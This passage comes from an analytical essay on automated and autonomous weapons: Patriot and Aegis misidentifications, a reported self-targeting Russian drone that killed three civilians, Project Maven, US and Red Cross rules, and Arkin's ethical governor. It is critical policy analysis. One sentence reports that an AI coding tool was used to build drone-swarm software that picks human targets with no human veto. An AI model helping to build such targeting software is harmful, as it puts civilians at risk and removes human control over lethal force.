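The battery also lacked most of the information that could have corrected the software's mistake. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters through a radio relay with another battery. This may have made it harder to get the Mode 1 codes, and it kept the crew from seeing the wider airspace. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had seen more of the airspace.

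Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but gave little attention to false alarms. This crew's automation bias therefore came partly from the Army's training. The US military's investigation found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, as the American Forces Press Service reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

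The crew may well have been frightened, since they thought a missile was about to hit them, which gives the argument for fearless machines some support. The British board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. An unmanned battery could have taken the risk of waiting more easily. But this battery was also protecting ground troops from ballistic missiles, so losing its radar might have led to deaths elsewhere. The designers of an unmanned battery would still have had to decide how long it should wait.

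### One mistake in 20,500 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), the Pentagon's advisory panel on science and technology, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Its record against ballistic missiles was excellent. Patriot engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot batteries shot down two of the aircraft, or one per roughly 20,500 sorties.

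But of the 11 engagements, nine were correct and two, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1, so even a tiny error rate produced a substantial share of wrong targets. If each of the coalition's 60 or so Patriot units had seen every flight once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations. At one fatal error per million, they would have shot down two or three aircraft.

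At these odds, the meaning of a missing IFF reply depends heavily on how often friendly transponders fail. Suppose enemy missiles always match the software's profile and never reply, while 1 friendly flight in 100 matches the profile and, independently, 1 in 100 fails to reply. The two signs together have a likelihood ratio of 10,000. With starting odds of 1 to 4,000, an enemy missile is then 71% likely. If 1 friendly transponder in 10 fails to reply, the likelihood ratio drops to 1,000 and the probability to 20%, but the operator would see the same symbol.

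These failure rates are invented, but the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. A missing reply was therefore weaker evidence of an enemy than a crew trained to trust the system would have assumed. The base rate for anti-radiation missiles may have been even lower, since neither the British summary nor the American one mentions Iraq firing any.

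### A second battery makes the same mistake

On 2 April 2003, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk when a Patriot battery near Karbala mistook his jet for an Iraqi missile. The battery alerted a command centre, which labelled the track hostile. Then a second battery reported a missile. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Super Hornet Shot Down in Friendly Fire Over Red Sea* (2024), the combined reports made the operators more confident that the threat was real.

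The command centre staff thought they "had to quickly launch a countermissile", according to the military's summary, quoted by NBC News in *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. They ordered the battery to launch status, and two interceptors brought down the jet, killing White. NBC also reported violations of procedure, but the summary did not explain why the batteries had misidentified the jet. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the military took more than 20 months to release the summary and disciplined nobody.

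Unlike the battery in Kuwait, this one was connected to other units, but that did not save White. The two Patriot batteries presumably used similar radars and software, so the second report may have added little independent evidence. A different kind of source, such as a radar aircraft that had tracked the jet from further away, would have been more useful. The Defense Science Board found that the links and software needed to combine tracks from different systems were "simply not there".

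There were also signs during the war that Patriot could report missiles that didn't exist. Robert Riggs, a reporter who was in a Patriot command post, described officers watching their screens when a technician from the manufacturer, Raytheon, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" His account appears in a Register article in the AI Incident Database. The system corrected some of these false reports itself, but not all of them.

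### Settings that mattered more than calm

The Vincennes and the battery in Kuwait had very different equipment, but four of the same design choices shaped both decisions.

| Setting | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot battery in Kuwait, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of the criteria | An unidentified aircraft from Iran started as an assumed enemy | Flight profiles of anti-radiation missiles from around the world |
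| Operating mode | People interpreted the data and decided | Software classified the target and a crew trained to trust it fired |
| Default when identification failed | Treat a closing aircraft as hostile | Count silence as a sign of a missile |
| Time allowed | 3 minutes 40 seconds from the captain's first warning to his decision | About one minute |

The Aegis data were accurate, but the frightened crew misread them. A machine that acted on the altitude data alone would have avoided their mistake about the descent, but it might still have fired, because the airliner was an assumed enemy by default. In Kuwait, a perfectly calm crew would have seen the same symbol, received no transponder reply and had the same minute to decide. Software that doesn't panic could still shoot down a Tornado if its category for missiles were wide enough to include one.

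The default is probably the most important setting, because it determines what the machine does when other evidence is poor. An aircraft may be silent because it is hostile, because its transponder has failed or because its pilot is listening to another frequency. A machine that treats silent aircraft as hostile has a low firing threshold, even if nobody has set one explicitly. But a ship that treated every silent aircraft as harmless would have ignored the Iranian F-4s that threatened American ships in April 1988 without transmitting an identification code.

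More time helps only if it brings new information. Rogers waited while the aircraft closed from 20 miles to 10, but the new information that influenced him most was wrong. Waiting might have helped the Patriot crew even if they had done nothing else, because the software would probably have corrected its error as the Tornado's path changed.

### What changed afterwards

Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude directly on the large Aegis screens, and look for a way to make the IFF query follow the selected aircraft automatically. He also wanted more research on stress, and exercises with some target drones flying like airliners. Crowe added that the screens should show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The Secretary of Defense approved the recommendations with his commanders' changes and sent them on for action.

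These measures would help a crew read the evidence correctly, but Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement and did not propose dropping the "assumed enemy" label. He did suggest telling Iran that the United States would presume an aircraft harmless only if it crossed the Gulf above 25,000 feet. Crist rejected this because the matter was already being handled through international aviation channels. Crist also issued a letter of censure to Rogers's air-defence adviser for failing to check his information, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

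After the Tornado was lost, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado to give a cockpit warning of any IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was implementing the recommendations. The Defense Science Board called for repairs to Mode 4, safe return corridors for friendly aircraft and better sharing of information between systems.

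It also recommended giving Patriot operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It found that the automatic approach suited heavy missile attacks, but not a war with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. More control will help only if operators can check the machine's identification against other information. An operator who sees just a missile symbol and a countdown has little basis for deciding whether to delay the shot or approve it. The Vincennes crew had plenty of control and good data, but still misidentified the airliner.

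Better technology has not eliminated these errors. On 22 December 2024, after an attack by Yemen's Houthi rebels, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s in the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. The ship's crew had mistaken the jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment before the shooting, and quotes the Navy investigation's finding that the captain had "low situational awareness".

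The investigators found that "multiple data points" should have shown the aircraft were friendly, The Washington Times (2025) reported. They also thought physiological and psychological factors may have made it harder for the crew to understand what was happening, according to Task & Purpose. The Gettysburg also targeted a third Navy jet but did not fire at it.

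## The self-targeting drone at Zaporizhzhia and the rules for such weapons

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, apparently after choosing its own target. Nobody could call it off once it was in the air, whereas the air-defence crews had about a minute or more in which somebody could have decided not to fire. If the reports are right, the drone was an autonomous weapon, and its makers had removed both the person who might panic and the chance for a person to correct a mistake.

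### An attack on a petrol station

The New York Times published the main investigation on 24 August. According to the Hindustan Times' retelling, *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, Russian operators launched about six small fixed-wing drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. None transmitted radio signals. As one drone approached, its software chose what to hit, most likely the propane tanks that its developers had trained it to recognise.

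The drone never reached them. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, it failed to get round a building near the station, crashed into an apartment block and blew up close to people who had taken shelter there. Three of them died of their injuries: Oleksiy Svirin, 41, Roman Karpiy, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, who was 19 and studying accounting.

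The first official account was different. That evening the regional administration reported that a drone had hit the grounds of a petrol station, killing two people and injuring nine, according to RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026). Officials may have been combining several attacks, because the head of the administration, Ivan Fedorov, had said earlier that Russian forces had been attacking the city's petrol stations since the morning (quoted in IRTAFAX's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви*). His remark also makes it unlikely that the software picked a petrol station by mistake, because it indicates that people had chosen petrol stations as targets.

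### What the wreckage showed

Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators examined the remains of this drone and other Molniya drones that had struck the city. They found video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They also found the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that retails from $249. Reporters photographed the computer inside two unexploded drones, and Nvidia confirmed that it had made the product. But the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, as Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out.

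A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but much weaker evidence that software chose the target. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* explains that a drone without a radio could simply follow a programmed route. Stronger evidence came from the computer module in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian officials said the module was not encrypted and held terrain images for navigation, along with code listing the kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

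If that is accurate, the drone could select its own target. It crashed before reaching any target, so it is an inference that it selected one on this flight and that the target was propane tanks.

There also seems to be more than one version of the drone. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises the Ukrainian government, published a picture of a Molniya that he said had only a camera and a computer, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. But Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* describes such a drone with a different computer, the FlyCore FC-202. The contents of one drone are therefore only rough evidence of what another carried.

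The Ukrainian account is probably right about the type of weapon. Investigators had found similar wreckage before the July attack, and by October Beskrestnov was reporting dozens of such drones a day around Zaporizhzhia, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. But nearly all of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, so it doesn't independently confirm the account. Rzeczpospolita quotes Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, as saying that if the findings hold up, the July attack was the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a targeting system killing civilians.

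### No fear, and no way to stop

Nobody panicked in this account. The second premise is that a machine needs no drive to preserve itself, and the drone fits this better than a humanoid robot does because it is built to destroy itself. The third premise is that such a machine can hold fire when in doubt. The drone could have done so only if someone had programmed a condition for holding fire, and none of the reports describes one.

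The software was comparing what its camera saw with a category of object, not checking for threats, so its attack on a propane tank that threatened nobody was not a false alarm either. Even a well-calibrated 99% confidence that the object was a tank would not show whether the tank was a lawful target or who was standing next to it. The operators had decided what to attack before launch, and nobody could check for bystanders when the drone arrived.

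The choice of target and the crash are separate failures, so fixing one would not fix the other. Suppose that out of 100 drones like this one, the software picks the wrong object once, and 10 hit something on the way. Perfect recognition would prevent only one of those eleven or so errors. Better flying would prevent the other ten, but the drones would then explode among propane tanks at petrol stations, where staff and drivers might be, so this drone could have killed more people than it did if it had worked as intended.

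An operator with a video link might have seen the wall or the people beside it and steered away, but would have had little time. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers about 83 metres in the three seconds a person might need to notice somebody and react. People behind a building would come into view too late. It is also doubtful that the operator would have wanted to steer away, since the same force had spent the day attacking petrol stations.

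Both armies have practical reasons to rely less on the operator. They jam radio signals so heavily along the front that many radio-controlled drones fail before they arrive, and a radio link can reveal where the operator is. Their usual solution is what soldiers call last-mile autonomy, in which an operator finds and designates a target and software tracks it for the final seconds after the signal is lost. In Ukrainian tests in September, each drone had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. A person still chose the vehicle in those tests, whereas at Zaporizhzhia the operators chose a petrol station and left the software to find a target there.

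Russia was not the first to let software make that choice. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut two years earlier in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. Their Ukrainian maker said of the area selected for the attack, "we know everything will be dead". A drone used that way doesn't need to reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians if no civilians are there, so civilians' safety depends on whether the person who selected the area was right that it contained none.

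### Project Maven in Somalia

Keeping a person in charge of each attack would prevent some of these errors. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began years before self-targeting drones were used in the war in Ukraine, provides evidence on whether AI makes targeting more accurate when people keep that control. Its software picks out people and vehicles in drone footage and other images so that analysts and commanders can find targets faster, but people still decide whether to attack. Maven's supporters claim that it makes strikes more accurate and less harmful to civilians, which is a version of the fourth premise.

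*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars published on 18 November 2026, found no evidence for this in one of the first places where the US military used the software. Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle airbase in Somalia, where American special forces were stationed, and civilian harm increased afterwards, according to the study. The Intercept's version is headlined *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

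The number of strikes that Maven's algorithms assisted is classified, so outsiders can't run the most informative test, which would compare strikes that used the software with strikes in the same months that didn't. They can compare the periods before and after Maven arrived, but any difference may be due to something else that changed around the same time.

American forces carried out 35 strikes in Somalia in 2017 and 47 in 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). With 34% more strikes, civilian deaths would have risen by about a third even if each strike was as dangerous to civilians as before. The military said its Somali partners had become more capable and were helping to develop more targets.

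Dividing deaths by strikes would correct for this, but perhaps by too much. If Maven found some of the extra targets, the strikes on them were part of its effect, and the number of deaths per strike would leave that part out.

President Trump loosened the restrictions on strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, so a comparison with strikes before that March would mix the effects of the looser rules with those of Maven. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan. Results from Somalia may not apply to a war with stricter rules.

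Sources also disagree on the number of deaths. In 2019 Amnesty International investigated five strikes and reported at least 14 civilians killed, while the US military denied any civilian deaths, according to AFP's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* (2019). The US command for Africa has since confirmed 6 civilian deaths in all its years of operations in Somalia. Airwars estimates up to 170, in 103 suspected incidents, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*. The official count is too small to show a rise or a fall. Airwars may have counted enough deaths to show one, but a rise could partly reflect better reporting from the places the strikes hit.

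One attack in Syria suggests how good detection could add to civilian deaths. In October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha. Shabibi writes that Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor, Barakat, says the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Two died and Barakat lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

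The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander had to judge who was in it. Software that misses fewer vehicles can lead to more mistaken attacks, even if people's judgement gets no worse. Suppose a force without the software notices 100 vehicles near its raids and mistakenly destroys 2 harmless ones. If the software helps it notice 200, and people judge each one as well as before, it will mistakenly destroy 4.

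The Somali figures can't establish that this happened there. They are weak evidence that Maven caused deaths and no evidence that it prevented any. The Pentagon knows which strikes the software assisted and could publish a comparison with the strikes it didn't.

### Design requirements in the rules

The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. These duties fall on people and don't specify what a weapon must be able to do, though some newer rules are more specific.

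Directive 3000.09 is the US military's policy on autonomy in weapons. It allows autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before use. The January 2023 edition requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force.

The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

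A drone without an antenna cannot ask an operator what to do, so under this rule it would have to be able to end the attack by itself. Its programmers would have to specify in advance when it should stop, such as when it has found no matching object within two minutes or has no clear path to the target. This programmed restraint works only if the drone's sensors can detect the condition in time. A rule about blocked paths would not have helped at Zaporizhzhia if the software hadn't detected the building until the drone was too close to turn.

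Terminating an attack is also harder for a flying bomb than for a robot with a rifle, which only has to hold its fire. The drone must come down somewhere, so it would have to disarm its warhead first and steer towards open ground, if any was within reach. Some of the Russian drones landed largely intact without exploding, but that isn't an abort function, since a warhead that failed to go off on impact may still explode when somebody touches it.

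The rule leaves a large gap for bystanders because it measures success by what the commander intended. If a commander meant to blow up propane tanks with drivers queueing beside them, a drone that hit the tanks on time would comply. Protection for the drivers has to come from the law of war or from limits on where people may use the weapon.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon much as the Pentagon does, but stresses that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. It wants a treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. The restrictions it has proposed since 2021 include using such weapons only against objects that are military by nature, keeping them away from civilians, limiting how long and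 over what area they operate, and ensuring a person can supervise them and switch them off in time.

Neither set of rules binds Russia. The table applies them to the Zaporizhzhia drone to show what each would require of a designer.

| Rule | What a designer would have to do | The drone, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Terminate or ask an operator (US directive) | Add an abort condition and a safe way to end the flight, or keep a working link | No link; no abort condition mentioned |
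| Do not target people (Red Cross) | Leave people out of the target categories | Trained on objects such as propane tanks |
| Do not be unpredictable (Red Cross) | Test whether users can foresee what it will strike, and where | Hit an apartment building instead of the tanks |
| Stay away from civilians (Red Cross) | Limit the area in which it can attack | Sent into a city |
| Allow timely deactivation (Red Cross) | Keep a link that works under jamming | No link |

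The limits on place and supervision would have covered this drone, but the ban on targeting people probably would not have, even though the drone killed three people. Those limits may matter more than the ban to people near a target, because an explosion can kill them even if the software isn't built to recognize people.

### Changes in American policy

The directive may change. A presidential memorandum signed on 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update it and required annual reviews after that. No new version seems to be public. In July, Tan (2026) argued for an update in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, on the grounds that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

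In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it, and the changes suggest that American thinking is moving toward a larger role for AI. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter that describes a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". At present, a human initiates them. According to the chapter, the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", though relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

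The official was describing present practice and the chapter was describing a possible future, so both may be accurate. But a person who only monitors a machine has to object before it acts, and the officials who cancelled the Kenwood school alert took between one and two minutes to do so.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 agreement has 128 parties and includes protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In early September 2026, the convention's group of governmental experts agreed on a text setting out what autonomous weapons are and what limits should apply to them. The group left open whether the eventual rules would be legally binding.

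Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who advocates a treaty, says the text covers human control before and during deployment. He sees two weaknesses: once a drone has lost contact, only what people did before the launch still counts, and the text assigns no responsibility to the companies that build the systems.

The convention's review conference then opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported binding rules on a short timetable, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so any one of them could block it. Some formal sessions were also cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, diplomats said in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ*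 (2026).

The talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. The experts have two years to draw up an instrument and recommend its legal status. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop".

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. The conference adopted no binding limits on weapons, so the outcome does not yet change the rules for an engineer designing a drone in 2026.

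### Regulated use or prohibition

The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest, since both want rules for autonomous weapons. The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to ban those that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and regulate the rest. According to Outlook India (2026), India opposes a blanket prohibition on military AI but wants rules on how states use such weapons and on the weapons' effects. The two sides mainly disagree about whether national rules and existing law are enough, and whether any autonomous weapon should be illegal no matter how carefully it is used.

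People who favour regulated use can point to cases where autonomy endangers few bystanders. Ukraine's defence ministry says that its newer interceptor drones can carry out much of an attack on an incoming Shahed, an uncrewed Russian attack drone, once an operator selects the target and gives the command. Letting the interceptor select the Shahed itself would be a small step, and in airspace closed to civilian flights it might kill nobody by mistake. A ban on all self-targeting would forbid this. A weapon that needs no radio link to an operator also keeps working when the enemy jams signals, and an army under attack will be reluctant to give that up because of rules its enemy ignores.

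They also argue that existing law holds commanders responsible for the weapons they launch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz doubts this works in practice, because international criminal law requires intent, and he writes that the operators at Zaporizhzhia "selected a target category, not a victim". That seems too generous to the operators. By most accounts they sent the drones to a particular petrol station in a city, and they could foresee that people would be near it. His objection is stronger for a weapon that searches a wide area for hours, because nobody could predict which street it would attack.

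One argument for prohibiting these weapons is that conditions at the target can change while the drone is in flight. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes more than eight minutes to cover 14 kilometres, and in that time a bus may arrive or a crowd may take shelter there. Without a link to the drone, even a conscientious commander can't respond. Some opponents also argue that machines cannot make the judgements the law requires.

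The UN human rights office warned before the conference that armed groups and criminals could increasingly acquire autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit them. Such groups can afford a $249 computer, and they may soon be able to get the software too. DroneXL (2026) reports that, according to the AI company Anthropic, a freelance Russian team used Anthropic's coding tool to build software for drone swarms that picks targets, including people, with no human veto. A treaty would not stop such a team, but it might make it harder for a government to hire them openly.

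Any agreement will be hard to enforce. Hindustan Times notes that a drone that tracks a target chosen by a person can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that chooses its own target. The difference is in the software. Investigators could read the software at Zaporizhzhia because nobody had encrypted it, but the next maker can easily encrypt theirs.

A requirement to include an abort function would be even harder to check. Inspectors can read a list of target categories from a recovered computer in minutes if it isn't encrypted. But they would need the owner's permission to test whether a drone would have turned away from a crowd, and they would have to run its software through hundreds of staged approaches with people in different places.

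## Arkin's ethical governor: a program that withholds fire

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist whose case for fearless machines appears in section one, has designed a program that consists mostly of conditions for holding fire. The Zaporizhzhia drone seems to have had no such conditions. Arkin calls the program an ethical governor, after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. The US Army Research Office funded the work with a three-year, $300,000 grant, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM.

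The governor checks actions, such as firing a missile, that another part of the robot's software, the behavioural controller, proposes before they reach the weapon. It does not look for targets itself. It provides programmed restraint, which means withholding fire because the situation does not meet a condition written in advance. This restraint would let a machine hold fire when in doubt, as the third premise claims it can, provided that the doubt shows up in the data the governor receives.

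### Prohibitions and obligations

*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes how the governor checks each response that the robot's controller proposes. If the response is permissible, the governor lets it through. If not, the governor replaces it with an acceptable alternative or with a null response, in which the robot takes no lethal action, and reports the broken rule to the operator.

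The rules, or constraints, are of two kinds. Prohibitions forbid certain attacks, and come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, which are a military's instructions on when its forces may fire. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement, and specify what the robot must attack on a particular mission. Let F₁, F₂ and so on stand for the prohibited conditions and O₁, O₂ and so on for the obligations. Let D mean that the robot has identified the target with enough confidence, and P that the expected harm to civilians is acceptable. The robot may fire only if

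D and (not F₁ and not F₂ and …) and (O₁ or O₂ or …) and P.

A single prohibition blocks a shot, and at least one obligation must apply before the robot can fire. Somebody must also have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it.

The obligation makes the program stricter than a list of prohibitions. A robot with prohibitions alone could attack anything that nobody had thought to protect. Arkin's robot holds fire unless its orders cover that kind of target in that place. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009), Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue that permission alone is inadequate, partly because an explicit obligation makes it clearer who is responsible for an attack. But the robot cannot choose to spare a target once every condition for firing is met.

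A missing obligation stops the robot from firing, but a missing fact about a protected place leaves it free to fire. One published prohibition applies when the robot has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark. If nobody has put the landmark on the robot's map, the robot will presumably not register that the target is near it, and the prohibition will not block the shot. A more cautious designer could require positive evidence that no protected place is nearby.

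### A funeral in a simulated cemetery

Arkin and his colleagues tested the governor in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. In one scenario, an uncrewed aircraft sent to find and attack enemy forces comes across enemy soldiers at a funeral.

1. The soldiers are inside a zone where the mission allows attacks, and the simulator identifies them as the enemy.
2. The controller, which the researchers had set to attack every identified enemy, proposes lethal force.
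3. The governor turns the incoming data into statements, including one that the target is near a cultural landmark, because the funeral is in a cemetery.
4. It checks the prohibitions first and finds that the one protecting cultural landmarks applies.
5. It blocks the attack and reports which rule was the reason.

The test showed that the program applies a rule correctly when it receives correct statements. Only the governor stopped the controller from attacking.

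The simulator supplied the labels, so the test did not cover recognition, such as using a camera to distinguish a soldier from a mourner or a cemetery from a walled garden. The test also did not compare the program with people. The researchers based the scenario loosely on an incident reported in 2006, in which the American military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral, so the program reproduced a decision that people had already made.

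The rule also protected the cemetery rather than the mourners, so it would not have applied if the same people had gathered a kilometre down the road. In that case, the governor would then have checked the obligations and its estimate of civilian harm.

### How the program weighs civilian harm

The governor uses a calculation to apply the legal rule against civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. It searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and release positions for a combination likely to destroy the target with little harm to civilians. It then compares the expected harm with a limit based on the target's military importance, which people set before the mission.

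In another simulated scenario, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected positions from which a 500-pound bomb would have damaged either building. It selected one that spared both but might have killed the people in the taxi, which the limit allowed.

The prototype minimises civilian harm only for the weapon it has chosen, not across all the weapons it carries. It starts with the most effective weapon and tries a weaker one only if every position for the first breaks a rule or exceeds the limit. A small missile might have spared the taxi, but the program stopped searching once it found an acceptable position for the bomb.

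### A number called guilt

A second component, the ethical adaptor, restricts the robot's weapons after a mistake. After each attack, it compares the harm the robot predicted with the harm that sensors and people report. If the reported harm is greater, the adaptor adds to a running total that Arkin and his colleagues call guilt. They stress that this is only a number and that the robot feels nothing. Each class of weapon has a limit, lowest for the most destructive, and the robot can no longer use a class once the total exceeds its limit. The total cannot fall during a mission unless an operator overrides it.

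In the published example, an uncrewed helicopter bombs an enemy unit, expecting no civilian harm. Ground forces find that two noncombatants have died, and the robot detects serious damage to a civilian building. Each death counts 1 point, underestimating the deaths counts 50 and underestimating the damage counts 25. The program multiplies the sum by 0.75 because the mission is of medium importance:

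0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75.

The helicopter can no longer use its bombs but continues with missiles. Its second attack also kills more noncombatants than estimated, which brings the total to the maximum of 100 and shuts off all its weapons. It can still carry out reconnaissance.

Arkin and his colleagues chose these weights as arbitrary placeholders, but the weights show what a designer would have to decide. A single death among friendly forces has infinite weight and disarms the robot at once. A noncombatant death that the robot predicted, and that the target's importance allowed, adds only 0.75 points on this mission, so it would take more than 130 such deaths to shut off every weapon. The total therefore depends mostly on how wrong the robot's predictions were, and much less on how many civilians it killed.

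*Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, an article from the technology-ethics institute IEET, objects that programmed guilt takes effect only after the weapon has done something terrible, and says Arkin admits this. Arkin and colleagues answer that a robot able to lay down its arms after an unexpected result is better than one that can't. That seems right, since the mechanism might prevent further harm. But it works only if somebody or something detects the mistake. A robot that mistakes a civilian for a gunman and kills him will record one dead enemy and no civilian harm. Unless a person corrects the record, its guilt stays at zero and it keeps all its weapons.

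### Making an operator accept responsibility

The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that using fully autonomous robots in war is unethical because somebody must be responsible for any war crime, and it would be unjust to blame the commander for what the robot did. Arkin's answer to this objection is the third component, the responsibility advisor. Before a mission, it checks the operator's identity and training. It then displays every obligation in plain language with related cases from the news, followed by any prohibitions that have changed since the training. The operator has to accept them one by one and type their name before the mission can begin.

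In a feasibility test, an experimenter played an untrained user in two missions, and the program displayed the right rules both times. This showed that the screens worked, but not that reading them changed anybody's decisions. The researchers were still studying that effect in 2009.

The procedure makes it easier to trace who approved an attack, but it only partly answers Sparrow, because an operator can accept responsibility only for what he could reasonably foresee. Someone who ticks a box for "return fire at gunmen" has agreed to that order, but not to the robot treating a boy with a firework as a gunman, and he may have no way to know how often it will make that mistake.

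The advisor also handles overrides. If the governor blocks a shot and the operator still wants the robot to fire, a second authorised person must agree, and the system sends a record to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to leave out this kind of override, so that the system can err only by not firing. A single operator can stop the robot immediately.

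The governor's published override logic has a weakness. An override reverses the governor's setting, so "fire" becomes "do not fire" and vice versa. Suppose an operator sees that the supposed gun is a bag of crisps and overrides a permission to fire. A moment later the governor receives better data and withdraws the permission itself. If the override is still on, it now reverses a refusal, and the weapon is free to fire. The rule requiring two people should catch this if the programmer applies it at that moment, but a separate stop command that always blocks the weapon would be safer.

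### The firework passes every check

Suppose a robot with a governor is guarding a street, under orders to shoot anyone who fires at people there. A boy lets off a firework, and the robot's perception software reports a hostile gunman with 97% confidence. The firing threshold is 95.2%, which follows from the 20-to-1 weighting in section one.

| Check | What the governor receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
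| Identification | Hostile gunman, 97% confidence | Above the threshold |
| Prohibitions | No hospital or landmark nearby; target not wounded or surrendering | None applies |
| Obligation | Order to shoot anyone who opens fire in this street | Applies |
| Civilian harm | One rifle shot, no bystanders near the target | Acceptable |

The governor permits the shot. Every rule has worked as written, including the calculation of civilian harm, which leaves out the boy because the software has labelled him an enemy.

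If the software had reported 60% confidence, the governor would have blocked the shot. The design also allows the robot to try to identify the target better when confidence is low, for example by moving to where it can see his hands. But it will do so only if the software's confidence is low when it should be, and the software behind the false alarms at Kenwood and in San José was much too confident.

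The governor reassesses the evidence every time the controller proposes an action, so each check is another chance for error, as each frame is for a school camera. If the robot's confidence fluctuates between 85% and 97%, a single high reading could allow a shot. Requiring the confidence to stay above the threshold for several seconds would help, but it would also slow the response to a real gunman.

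### The objection from perception

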